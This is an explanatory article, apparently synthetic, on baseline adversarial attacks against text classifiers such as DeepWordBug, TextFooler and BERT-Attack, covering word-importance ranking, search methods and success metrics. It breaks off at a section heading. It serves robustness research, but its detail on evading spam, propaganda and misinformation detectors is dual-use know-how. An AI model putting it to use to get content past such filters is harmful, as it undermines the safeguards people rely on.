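# Baseline adversarial attacks on text classifiers and how they are used to evaluate robustness

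## What an attack on a text classifier is

An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a procedure that makes small edits to a text until the classifier mislabels it, though a human reader would still label it correctly. The model under attack is called the target classifier. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published several of these procedures, including DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and others adopted them as standard tests of how robust a classifier is.

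A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier labels a film or restaurant review as positive or negative. A classifier for AG's News, a widely used collection of news items, picks one of four topics: world, sports, business, or science and technology. Spam filters and fake-news detectors classify an email as spam or not, or an article as fake or not. Most of these systems compute a probability for each label and report the most probable one. For example, a review might get 0.99 for positive and 0.01 for negative. An attacker who can see those probabilities can tell that an edit is helping long before the label changes.

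### From words to probabilities

The simplest classifiers add up evidence word by word. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two such filters in the mid-2000s. One of them, naive Bayes, scores a message $X$ containing the words $X_1, \dots, X_n$ like this:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

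A word that is more common in spam raises a message's total score, a word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers it, and the filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. Adding enough words that lower the score will therefore bring any message under the threshold.

Neural classifiers turn each word into a vector of numbers and combine the vectors in ways that depend on word order. Two older designs appear throughout the attack papers: the convolutional network (WordCNN), which slides small filters along neighbouring words, and the LSTM, which reads the words in sequence and carries a memory forward. Both usually look words up in a dictionary. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepWordBug, points out that the model replaces any word missing from the dictionary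 with a single "unknown" vector. Misspelling "heart" as "herat" can therefore remove the word from the classifier's input, even though a person can still read it.

BERT, a language model introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google in *BERT* (2018), works on sub-word tokens. Its fixed vocabulary contains whole common words and fragments from which it can assemble rarer ones; *What the [MASK]?* (2020), a survey of BERT models for different languages, names the splitting algorithm as WordPiece. BERT is first trained as a masked language model, learning to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and trains the whole model on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A masked language model can be the basis of the classifier under attack, and it can also help the attacker by filling in blanks with replacement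 words.

### Adversarial examples in images and in text

The idea of an adversarial example came to text from image recognition, where it has a neat definition. Gao and colleagues state it for a classifier $F$ and an input $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \Delta\mathbf{x}, \qquad \|\Delta\mathbf{x}\|_p < \epsilon, \qquad F(\mathbf{x}') \neq F(\mathbf{x})$$

The attacker adds a small number to each pixel, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the total change. The choice of $p$ determines what is limited: $L_\infty$ limits the largest change to any one pixel, $L_2$ the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_0$ the number of pixels that change. If the limit $\epsilon$ is low enough, nobody can see the difference.

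None of this carries over directly. Words are symbols, and there is no such thing as "heart" plus 0.01. The attacker could add the 0.01 to the word's vector instead, but then, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, observe, it is hard to get from the altered vector back to a valid word. Taking the nearest word in the vector space may produce something irrelevant. Visibility is the other trouble. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so the image researcher's guarantee that a person will notice nothing is simply unavailable. (There is an exception at the margins. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, includes one called Bad Characters,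 which uses invisible Unicode characters and look-alike letters. DeepWordBug and its successors leave their edits in plain sight.)

Text attacks therefore need some other notion of a small change, and they have mostly used two. DeepWordBug counts edit distance, the minimum number of character operations that turn one text into the other. TextFooler relies on closeness of meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced it, require of an adversarial example $X_{\text{adv}}$ that

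$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a minimum similarity. In practice Sim is sentence-encoder similarity: a separate model turns each text into a vector, and the attack computes the cosine of the angle between the two. In one TextFooler example, a BERT classifier gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 99% probability of being positive. Change "perfect" to "spotless" and it is 100% sure that the sentence is negative.

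Neither condition involves the correct label. Attacks use similarity as a substitute because a program can calculate it but cannot look up the correct label of a sentence that nobody has labelled. However, similar sentences can have different correct labels. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "the food was good", where a masked language model may well suggest "bad" in place of "good". The new sentence is fluent and differs by one word, but a classifier that now labels it "negative" is correct. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but still changes the correct label if the task is to distinguish Modern from Early Modern English.

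An adversarial example is an edited text that the target classifier gets wrong although its correct label has not changed. Attackers impose constraints on edit distance, similarity or grammar to try to keep the correct label the same, but only human readers can determine how often this works.

### Access and goals

Attackers differ in how much of the classifier they can see. With *white-box* access, they have its parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a single backward pass through the model gives an approximate ranking of all the possible edits, whereas testing them directly requires a separate run for each.

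With *score-based black-box* access, the attacker can only submit texts (each submission is a query) and read the probabilities the classifier returns. Jin and colleagues assume this kind of access, as do Garg and Ramakrishnan, who call it the "soft-label" setting. Gao and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are more realistic because companies run their classifiers on their own servers and keep the parameters there. Their example is Google's Perspective API, an online service that judges whether a message is toxic. This is a good reason to assume that attackers can't see the gradients, but a weaker reason to assume that they can see the probabilities, since a filter that only delivers or blocks an email never reveals them.

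*Label-only* access is the hardest setting, and Lowd and Meek had already devised an attack for it. They start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. They edit the legitimate message by removing words that aren't in the spam, then adding words that are, and check the label after each change until it flips. This gives them two messages that differ by a single word, one just inside the spam threshold and one just outside it. They then add dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is barely spam. Any word that gets it delivered is a "good" word, which the attacker can add to future spam.

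Attacks can also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "sports" for a business story. The two are the same when there are only two labels, as in most published results on sentiment.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper that accompanied the software library, break every attack into four components:

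- The *goal function* looks at the classifier's output and decides whether the attack has succeeded.
- The *transformation* generates candidate edits, for instance every listed synonym of a word, or every way of swapping two neighbouring letters.
- The *constraints* throw out candidates that break a rule, such as a minimum similarity to the original or a ban on changing the part of speech.
- The *search method* decides which candidates to try, and in what order.

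TextFooler's goal is to make the classifier give any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with another whose word vector is close to the original's. Its constraints cover word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity as measured by a sentence encoder. Its search goes through the words from most to least important and keeps the best replacement it finds for each.

The search space is the set of edited texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. It can be very large even for short texts. The movie reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked average 20 words, and TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements for a word. If every word had 50 candidates, a 20-word review would have $51^{20}$ versions, or roughly $10^{34}$, before the constraints removed any. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per review. The search covers only a tiny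 fraction of the possible texts, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

### The usual measures

Attack papers usually report four numbers. *After-attack accuracy* is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked texts, all originally classified correctly, for which the attack finds an adversarial example. *Perturbation rate* is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. *Queries per text* is the average number of times the attack queries the classifier for each text.

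TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives the results of running DeepWordBug against an LSTM that classifies movie reviews. Before the attack, the classifier got 157 of 200 reviews right, an accuracy of 78.5%. The 43 it got wrong needed no attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of the 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still got the other 29 right, so its accuracy after the attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%.

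The two headline measures are thus the same result over different denominators. If $A_0$ is the accuracy before the attack and $A_1$ the accuracy after it, then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified reviews that it caused the model to misclassify, is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%.

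Comparing two results by the raw drop in accuracy can mislead, so the success rate should be calculated first. On fake news, the same attack took BERT from 97.8% to 19.3%, a fall of 78.5 points against 74.5 for the movie reviews, but its success rate was lower, at 80.3%. The drop was bigger because BERT had classified more of the fake news texts correctly before the attack. Both accuracies in the formula must also come from the same texts. Jin and colleagues give BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews as 96.1% on the standard test set and 97.0% on the sample they attacked, and only the second figure belongs in the formula.

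The perturbation rate should be read alongside the length of the text. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in the short movie reviews, which is three or four words. In the longer IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, it changed 6.1%, or about thirteen words. Averages also depend on which texts they include. In the DeepWordBug run, the attack changed 15.5% of words and made 32.7 queries on average, but the documentation attributes both figures to "157 successful attacks" when only 128 succeeded. Leaving out failed attacks can make the average number of queries misleadingly low, because a failed search may use many queries before it stops.

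### From spam filters to the baseline attacks

Spammers were already attacking text classifiers in the mid-2000s, writing "vi@gra" for a word the filters had learned and padding their messages with innocent words. Lowd and Meek found that adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either of their filters with no feedback, and that 30 words were enough for an attacker who could send test messages. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. After the discovery in 2013 that tiny changes to pixels could fool neural image classifiers, researchers tried to apply the same gradient methods to text, with the difficulties described above. DeepWordBug, published by Gao and colleagues in 2018, misspells the important words and doesn't use gradients. In 2019 Ren and colleagues published PWWS and Jin and colleagues published TextFooler, which both replace words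 with synonyms. PWWS is named after the "probability weighted word saliency" it uses to order its substitutions. Three attacks from 2020 use a masked language model to generate their edits: BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan), BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, *BERT-ATTACK*) and CLARE (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*).

| Attack | Introduced by | What it edits |
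| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | Gao and colleagues | Characters: swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in an important word |
| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | Words: swaps in a near neighbour from a fixed set of word vectors |
| PWWS | Ren and colleagues | Words: swaps in a synonym from the WordNet database, or a name for another name of the same type |
| BERT-Attack | Li and colleagues | Words: swaps in a word that BERT predicts for that position |
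| BAE | Garg and Ramakrishnan | Words: replaces a word, or inserts one beside it, with BERT's guess for a blank |
| CLARE | Li and colleagues | Words: replaces one, inserts one, or merges two neighbours into one |

A published attack becomes a baseline when other researchers run it as a standard test or expect new attacks to outperform it. Jin and colleagues proposed TextFooler for this role by calling it "A Strong Baseline" in their paper's subtitle, and they released their code, trained classifiers and test texts with the paper. The BERT-Attack and BAE papers both compare their attacks with TextFooler, and the CLARE paper compares its attack with TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

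Convenience was a large part of the reason. Morris and colleagues wrote in *TextAttack* that reimplementing earlier attacks was slow and error-prone, partly because papers left out small details that affect the results. Their library now offers 24 attacks, including all six in the table, as "attack recipes", which are ready-made versions with the settings filled in. However, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing the recipes with their default settings. The original papers set their constraints differently, so a higher success rate may only reflect a looser constraint.

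## How an attack chooses which words to change

An attacker with score-based black-box access can learn about the target classifier only by querying it. The attacker needs to find out which words the classifier's decision depends on and which replacements for them will change the label. Trying every replacement for every word would reveal both but take many queries, so most of the baseline attacks start with word importance ranking. They hide each word in turn, record how far the classifier's confidence falls, and begin editing with the word that caused the largest fall. The ranking does not determine whether they misspell that word or replace it with another.

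### Hiding one word at a time

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The food was really good" a 0.96 probability of being positive. The attacker submits the sentence five more times, hiding a different word each time.

| Hidden word | P(positive) | Drop | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.96 | 0.00 | 5 |
| food | 0.94 | 0.02 | 3 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4 |
| really | 0.90 | 0.06 | 2 |
| good | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1 |

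The ranking takes six queries, one for the full sentence and one for each word. The attack edits "good" first and moves on to "really" only if the label hasn't changed.

The simplest of DeepWordBug's scores, which Gao and colleagues call replace-1, is exactly this drop:

$$\mathrm{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_1,\dots,\text{unknown},\dots,x_n)$$

$F$ is the classifier's score for its original label, and "unknown" is the dictionary's entry for unrecognised words. Using the same stand-in for every word makes the scores comparable.

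BERT-Attack puts BERT's mask token in place of the word. Li and colleagues define its score as

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\backslash w_i})$$

where $S_{\backslash w_i}$ is the sentence with word $w_i$ masked and $o_y$ is the logit of the correct label, meaning the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Logits have an advantage when the classifier is nearly certain. A probability of 0.999 may barely move when a word disappears, while the logit underneath it falls noticeably. The catch is that the attacker needs a classifier that returns raw scores. After ranking, BERT-Attack keeps only a set percentage of the words, those at the top of the list, and leaves the rest alone.

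TextFooler deletes the word altogether, and its score has an extra term for deletions that change the label. Let $d_i$ be the fall in the original label's score when the attack deletes word $i$, and let $r_i$ be the rise in the new label's score if the deletion changes the label. Jin and colleagues define the word's importance as

$$I_i = \begin{cases} d_i & \text{when the label stays the same} \\[4pt] d_i + r_i & \text{when the label changes} \end{cases}$$

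In the invented example, suppose deleting a word has the same effect as hiding it. Without "good", the probability of positive is 0.41 and the probability of negative is 0.59, so the label changes. The probability of positive falls by 0.96 − 0.41 = 0.55 and the probability of negative rises by 0.59 − 0.04 = 0.55, so "good" gets a score of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

With two labels, TextFooler's bonus for deletions that flip the label never changes the ranking, because one label gains whatever the other loses, and a deletion that flips the label always causes a bigger drop than one that doesn't. With three or more labels, the bonus can change the ranking. Suppose a news classifier gives three topics probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first topic is correct. Deleting one word changes these to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and deleting another changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The second deletion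 lowers the correct topic's probability more (0.14 against 0.10), but the first flips the label, so TextFooler adds the new label's gain of 0.20 and ranks it higher, with a score of 0.30 against 0.14. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

Deleting a word and marking it unknown performed about equally across the tests in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), which used the same edits and constraints for both.

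All of these scores are computed by removing one word at a time, so they can underrate words that support the same label. If a review praises "good food and excellent service", removing either "good" or "excellent" leaves the other to support the positive label. Both words may get low scores even though changing both would flip the label.

### Other ways of scoring a word

Gao and colleagues designed two further scores for networks that read a text in sequence. The temporal head score measures what a word adds to the text before it, and the temporal tail score measures what it adds to the text after it:

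$$\mathrm{THS}(x_i) = F(x_1,\dots,x_i) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$$\mathrm{TTS}(x_i) = F(x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

For "really" in the invented sentence, the head score compares "The food was really" with "The food was", and the tail score compares "really good" with "good". The combined score adds them, with a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker sets:

$$\mathrm{CS}(x_i) = \mathrm{THS}(x_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{TTS}(x_i)$$

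Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce every head score in a single pass, but this only helps an attacker who can read the network's output after each word. An attacker who sees only the final probabilities has to query each opening fragment separately. The combined score also requires a query for each closing fragment, so it takes roughly twice as many queries as replace-1.

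PWWS deals with a different problem. A word can be very important to the classifier and still be a poor target, because none of its synonyms does any damage. Ren and colleagues therefore measure two things for each word. The first is its saliency $S_i$, which is the same drop as replace-1. The second is $\Delta P_i^*$, the drop in the correct label's probability when the attack swaps in the most damaging synonym available. The final score multiplies them, after a softmax function has turned the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one:

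$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The softmax reduces the effect of saliency on the score. In the invented example, "good" has a saliency of 0.55 and "The" has zero, but their weights are 0.30 and 0.17. If the best synonym for "good" lowers the probability by only 0.06, while the best one for "really" lowers it by 0.20, the scores are about 0.018 for "good" and 0.036 for "really", so PWWS would edit "really" first. This order is better informed, but the attack has to test every synonym of every word before making its first edit.

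An attacker with white-box access can rank words by gradient. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the score is the length of the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ (its measure of error) with respect to the word's vector $e_i$:

$$I_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(F(x), y) \right\rVert$$

If the model splits a word into several sub-word tokens, gradient-based attacks average the tokens' gradients. One backward pass is enough to rank every word in the text, so this method takes by far the least computation.

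Access to the model's internals doesn't make the ranking better, though. When Gao and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, its accuracy fell to 88.4% with gradient ranking and 37.8% with replace-1. Yoo and colleagues found that hiding or deleting words did at least as well as gradients in 12 of 15 comparisons. This is probably because a gradient describes the effect of moving a word's vector a tiny distance, whereas replacing the word moves it a long way. Hiding the word is a cruder test, but it changes the input by about as much as a replacement does.

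### The size of the search

Suppose a text has $W$ words and the attack has $T$ possible substitutes for each. Every word then has $T+1$ options, since the attack can also leave it alone. Multiplying the options together and subtracting the one combination that changes nothing gives the number of edited texts:

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

With 50 substitutes per word, the five-word restaurant review has about 345 million altered versions, and a 20-word review has the $10^{34}$ mentioned earlier. Each attack therefore follows a rule for choosing which versions to query. The usual rule is to prefer versions for which the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability.

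TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack use *greedy search with ranking*. The search goes down the ranked list of words once. At each word, it tries the available substitutes, keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label, and moves on, stopping as soon as the predicted label changes. It never updates the ranking, even though the first edit may have changed which words matter.

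*Full greedy search* tries every substitute for every word it hasn't yet changed, without ranking the words first. It keeps the single best edit, then repeats the search on the edited text. In the review with both "good" and "excellent", replacing one would expose the other's importance in the next round.

*Beam search* works the same way but keeps the best $b$ texts after each round instead of only one. It can therefore still find a successful attack when the first edit that scored best doesn't lead to one.

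*Genetic search* keeps a population of edited texts. In each generation it combines pairs of them, favouring those that come closest to fooling the classifier, and then replaces a random word in each new text with the most effective substitute. *Particle swarm search* also keeps a population. It mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text found so far in the whole population, and it considers substitutes for every word before it samples one.

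The table shows how the number of queries grows, based on the formulas in Yoo and colleagues' paper. The last column gives a rough maximum for a 20-word text with 50 substitutes per word. The calculation uses a beam of eight for beam search, and 60 texts and 20 generations for the two population methods.

| Search method | Queries grow with | Rough maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy with ranking | $W \cdot T$ | 1,000 |
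| Full greedy | $W^2 \cdot T$ | 10,500 |
| Beam | $b \cdot W^2 \cdot T$ | 77,000 |
| Genetic | $g \cdot p \cdot T$ | 60,000 |
| Particle swarm | $g \cdot p \cdot W \cdot T$ | 1,200,000 |

Here $p$ is the population size and $g$ is the number of generations. Real attacks usually need far fewer queries, because constraints remove most of the substitutes and the search stops when it succeeds. But doubling the length of a text doubles the number of queries for ranked greedy search and quadruples it for full greedy search.

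### What a more expensive search buys

New attacks often introduce both a new search method and a new set of allowed edits, so it is hard to tell which produced the improvement. Yoo and colleagues separated the two effects by running every search method on the same texts with the same substitutes and constraints. One target was a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, which they attacked on 1,000 texts.

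Yoo and colleagues drew substitutes from several sources. The *embedding list* contains a word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its substitute, much stricter than TextFooler's 0.7. The *HowNet list* comes from a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, and it has no minimum cosine similarity. With both lists, the substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole changed text had to score at least 0.9 against the original on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity.

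| Search method | Success, embedding list | Queries | Success, HowNet list | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, gradient ranking | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Greedy, words ranked by hiding | 33.2% | 187 | 92.3% | 344 |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 259 | 95.1% | 1,300 |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
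| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

Changing the list of substitutes had a much bigger effect than changing the search method. Switching from the embedding list to HowNet raised ranked greedy search from 33.2% to 92.3%. Particle swarm search beat ranked greedy search by 14 percentage points with the embedding list, using over 100 times as many queries, and by four points with HowNet, using about 180 times as many.

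Some search methods that use many queries don't succeed often enough to justify them. Across 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and substitute list, genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS ranking used more queries than full greedy search in eight of the 15, and its success rate was 2.5% lower on average.

Yoo and colleagues recommend greedy search with ranking for long texts. For texts of a sentence or two they prefer beam search, because the number of queries it needs grows quadratically with length and is still manageable at that size. With the embedding list, a beam of eight averaged 175 queries on short movie reviews, compared with 5,546 on Yelp. Beam search also changes the fewest words. On the Yelp texts that every method broke using the embedding list, it changed 3.2% of words, compared with 6.5% for ranked greedy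 search and 6.6% for particle swarm.

The best method also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Ranking the words in a 150-word review by hiding each one takes about 150 queries before the first edit. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries very low, random order and gradient ranking did better than hiding words because they could start editing at once. Hiding words did better than both as the cap rose, but on the longer texts full greedy and beam search eventually outperformed it.

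### How much the ranking matters

The benchmark suggests that ranking the words is sometimes almost useless. With the embedding list, trying the words in random order lowered the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points. Ranking looks far more important in the papers that introduced the baseline attacks.

Gao and colleagues compared their scores with a random choice of words, allowing 30 character edits per text. Averaged over eight datasets, random choice reduced a word-level LSTM's accuracy by 7% of its original value. The tail score reduced it by 68%, the combined score by 64%, replace-1 by 63% and the head score by 44%. Against a character-level convolutional network, replace-1 did best, with a 49% loss, and the head score was no better than random, at 11% for both. The head and tail scores assume that the classifier builds up its decision word by word, which a convolutional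 network doesn't do.

However, the reported drops in accuracy from changing randomly chosen words look too small. AG's News articles average 41 words in this experiment, so 30 edits to different words would misspell nearly three quarters of an average article, yet the LSTM's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. A drop that small seems implausible, so the true advantage of ranking words may be smaller than the averages imply.

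Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's ranking of words by importance by replacing it with a random choice of words, while keeping the substitution step and the share of changed words the same. On movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.5% under the ranked attack and 68.3% under the random one. On AG's News, the figures were 12.5% and 80.8%.

Li and colleagues found a smaller gap for BERT-Attack. They tested it on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack started from the most important words, to 20.2% when the order was random, and to 27.2% when it started from the least important words. Starting from the least important words still fooled BERT on about two thirds of the texts it had classified correctly, though the attack had to change 15.0% of the words, compared with 8.8% when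 it started from the most important.

Ren and colleagues compared different orders for replacing words, using the same WordNet synonyms each time. Replacing words from left to right reduced a word-level convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 10.0%, and replacing them in order of saliency reduced it to 9.6%. Across six pairs of classifier and dataset, saliency order was more effective than left-to-right order in three, equally effective in one and less effective in two. PWWS order was more effective than either in all six, and on the IMDB network it changed 3.8% of words, compared with about 15% for left-to-right order.

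The limit on edits explains how these results fit together. If only a change to "good" can flip the label in the earlier example, "The food was really good", then a random attack limited to one edit finds that word one time in five, while a ranked attack finds it every time. If the attack may edit all five words, every order eventually reaches "good", so a bad order wastes edits and queries but doesn't cause the attack to fail.

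DeepWordBug is an extreme case of the first situation. As published, it ranks the words and then edits them without querying the classifier again, so the ranking is its only information about the target. With a random ranking, it would just put typos in randomly chosen words. In Yoo and colleagues' test, by contrast, greedy search with a random order still chose the most damaging substitute for each word and could continue through the whole text.

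The similarity constraint probably explains the HowNet result, where the attack could also try every word but still did 20 points worse with random order. Each substitution moves the text a little further from the original, and once BERTScore falls to 0.9, the attack can't make any more changes. The constraint therefore indirectly limits the number of edits, and an attack that starts with unimportant words uses up its edits on them.

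The embedding list leaves so few options that the order in which the attack tries words hardly matters. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found that an average of only 0.72 neighbours per word pass the 0.9 threshold. Even with no constraints and the 50 nearest neighbours of each word to choose from, ranked and random order both succeeded 99.6% of the time against BERT on movie reviews. Ranking only made the attack somewhat more efficient, reducing the share of words changed from 20.2% to 16.6% and the number of queries from about 173 to about 154.

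| Test | Limit on edits | Success, ranked | Success, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug on a word-level LSTM, eight datasets | 30 character edits | 68% | 7% |
| TextFooler on BERT, movie reviews | Same share of words in both | 87% | 21% |
| BERT-Attack on BERT, MNLI | Set percentage of words | 91% | 76% |
| Yoo and colleagues, Yelp, HowNet list | Similarity of whole text | 92% | 72% |
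| Yoo and colleagues, Yelp, embedding list | Few substitutes available | 33% | 30% |
| Berger and colleagues, movie reviews | None | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The success rates in the first three rows are the falls in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

Berger and colleagues were harsher about the benchmark itself, arguing that the target models are too easy to break and the constraints too tight for anyone to learn much about search methods from such tests. Under the strict constraints, they tried an attack that picks both the words and the substitutes at random and keeps any change that helps, passing over the text repeatedly until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. It broke 17.3% of the movie reviews with about 15 queries each, while ranked greedy search broke 17.8% with about 30. Their criticism is fair for the embedding-list results but applies less well to HowNet on Yelp, where the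 choice of order made a large difference.

### Search comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have mostly used more queries to get higher success rates. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used beam search with substitutes from a masked language model. One target was a propaganda detector based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, which its developers had already trained on adversarial examples. Against it, BeamAttack succeeded on 97% of texts, compared with 32% for BERT-Attack and 17% for DeepWordBug. BeamAttack used about 10,300 queries per text, compared with 118 for BERT-Attack and 27 for DeepWordBug. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of beam search, because BeamAttack can also delete whole words, which neither of the other attacks does.

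Their experiments with the width of the beam are more informative, since they kept the same attack throughout. On 30 propaganda texts, a width of 10 succeeded on 93% and used 531 queries per text. A width of 20 succeeded on all of them with 1,334 queries. Going up to 100 raised the cost to 16,500 queries and could not improve the success rate any further, but it did bring the altered texts somewhat closer to the originals on automatic measures. (They also increased the number of substitutes per word along with the width, so the beam may not deserve all the credit.)

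Fazla and colleagues also tested ranking words with LIME, a general tool for explaining a classifier's decision. LIME queries the classifier on many copies of a text with different combinations of words hidden, then fits a simple model to the results to estimate each word's influence. Hiding words in combination might be expected to catch cases like "good" and "excellent" that single deletions miss. Against a BERT fact-checking classifier, attacks succeeded every time whether they used LIME or masked single words. LIME produced texts slightly closer to the originals but needed 5,520 queries instead of 733. On rumour detection, LIME succeeded on 70% of texts with 16,343 queries, while masking single words succeeded on 90% with 5,947.

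*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that picks the words to change at random instead of ranking them, and relies on its population of candidate texts to keep the useful changes. On movie reviews it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5%. GAversary made about twice as many queries as BAE and changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7%. It also has no constraint on part of speech or sentence similarity. This looser set of allowed edits could account for the whole difference in accuracy, so the result doesn't show that random choice with a population is better than ranking.

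An attack that makes fewer queries can still take longer to run. In the same paper, GAversary took 66 seconds to attack a set of movie reviews against a convolutional network, while BAE took 666 seconds despite making fewer queries. An attack also has to generate substitutes and check its constraints, which can take longer than the queries when the target classifier is small. Query counts matter most when the target is a remote service that charges for requests or limits them.

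*Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) reports a case where greedy search fails, in a field where software infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. On tasks where the attacker had to corrupt the examples with two edits, greedy search found no attacks, while exhaustive search and beam search with a width of 32 both did. The first edit seemed to have no effect until the second was made, so greedy search had no basis for selecting it. This problem is usually less severe with text classifiers that return probabilities, since a useful edit tends to change the probability at least slightly. That may be why full greedy search came within about three points of beam search with a width of eight on the Yelp reviews. The problem would be worse for an attacker who sees only the label, because every edit before the last one would appear to have no effect.

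## Character-level attacks

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug misspells them from the highest-ranked down until it reaches a fixed limit on character edits. It needs no synonym list or language model. Gao and colleagues chose misspellings because people can still read misspelled words. They cite a psychological study in which swapped letters slowed readers by only about 11%.

### How DeepWordBug misspells a word

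The attack has four edits, and it picks the letters at random.

| Edit | "Artist" | "Computer" | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Artsit | Comptuer | 2 |
| Substitute a letter | Arxist | Computnr | 1 |
| Delete a letter | Artst | Compter | 1 |
| Insert a letter | Articst | Comnputer | 1 |

The paper measures the size of a change by Levenshtein distance, a form of edit distance that counts single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions. In one of its examples, the attack changes "heart" to "herat" in "this film has a special place in my heart". Levenshtein distance has no operation for a swap, so this counts as two substitutions, "a" to "r" and "r" to "a".

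The attack adds up these edit distances and stops when the total reaches a set limit. Suppose the limit is 4 and the four highest-ranked words are "heart", "special", "place" and "film", in that order. A swap counts as 2, so the attack could misspell two words, as "herat" and "speical". A deletion counts as 1, so it could misspell all four, for example as "hert", "spcial", "plce" and "flm". DeepWordBug doesn't query the classifier again after ranking the words, so it keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the first typo was enough. The version in TextAttack instead uses greedy search, which tests edits against the classifier and stops when one succeeds, so its results are for a slightly different attack from the one in the paper.

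A random edit can also turn one real word into another, because many words differ by only one letter. Three of the five ways to delete a letter from "heart" produce real words ("hart", "heat" and "hear"). Gao and colleagues consider this kind of change unlikely, because there are about eight billion seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words, but they treat a misspelling as a random string. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a case from image generation in which changing one character turned one word into another and the model drew a different object.

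### What a misspelling does to the classifier's input

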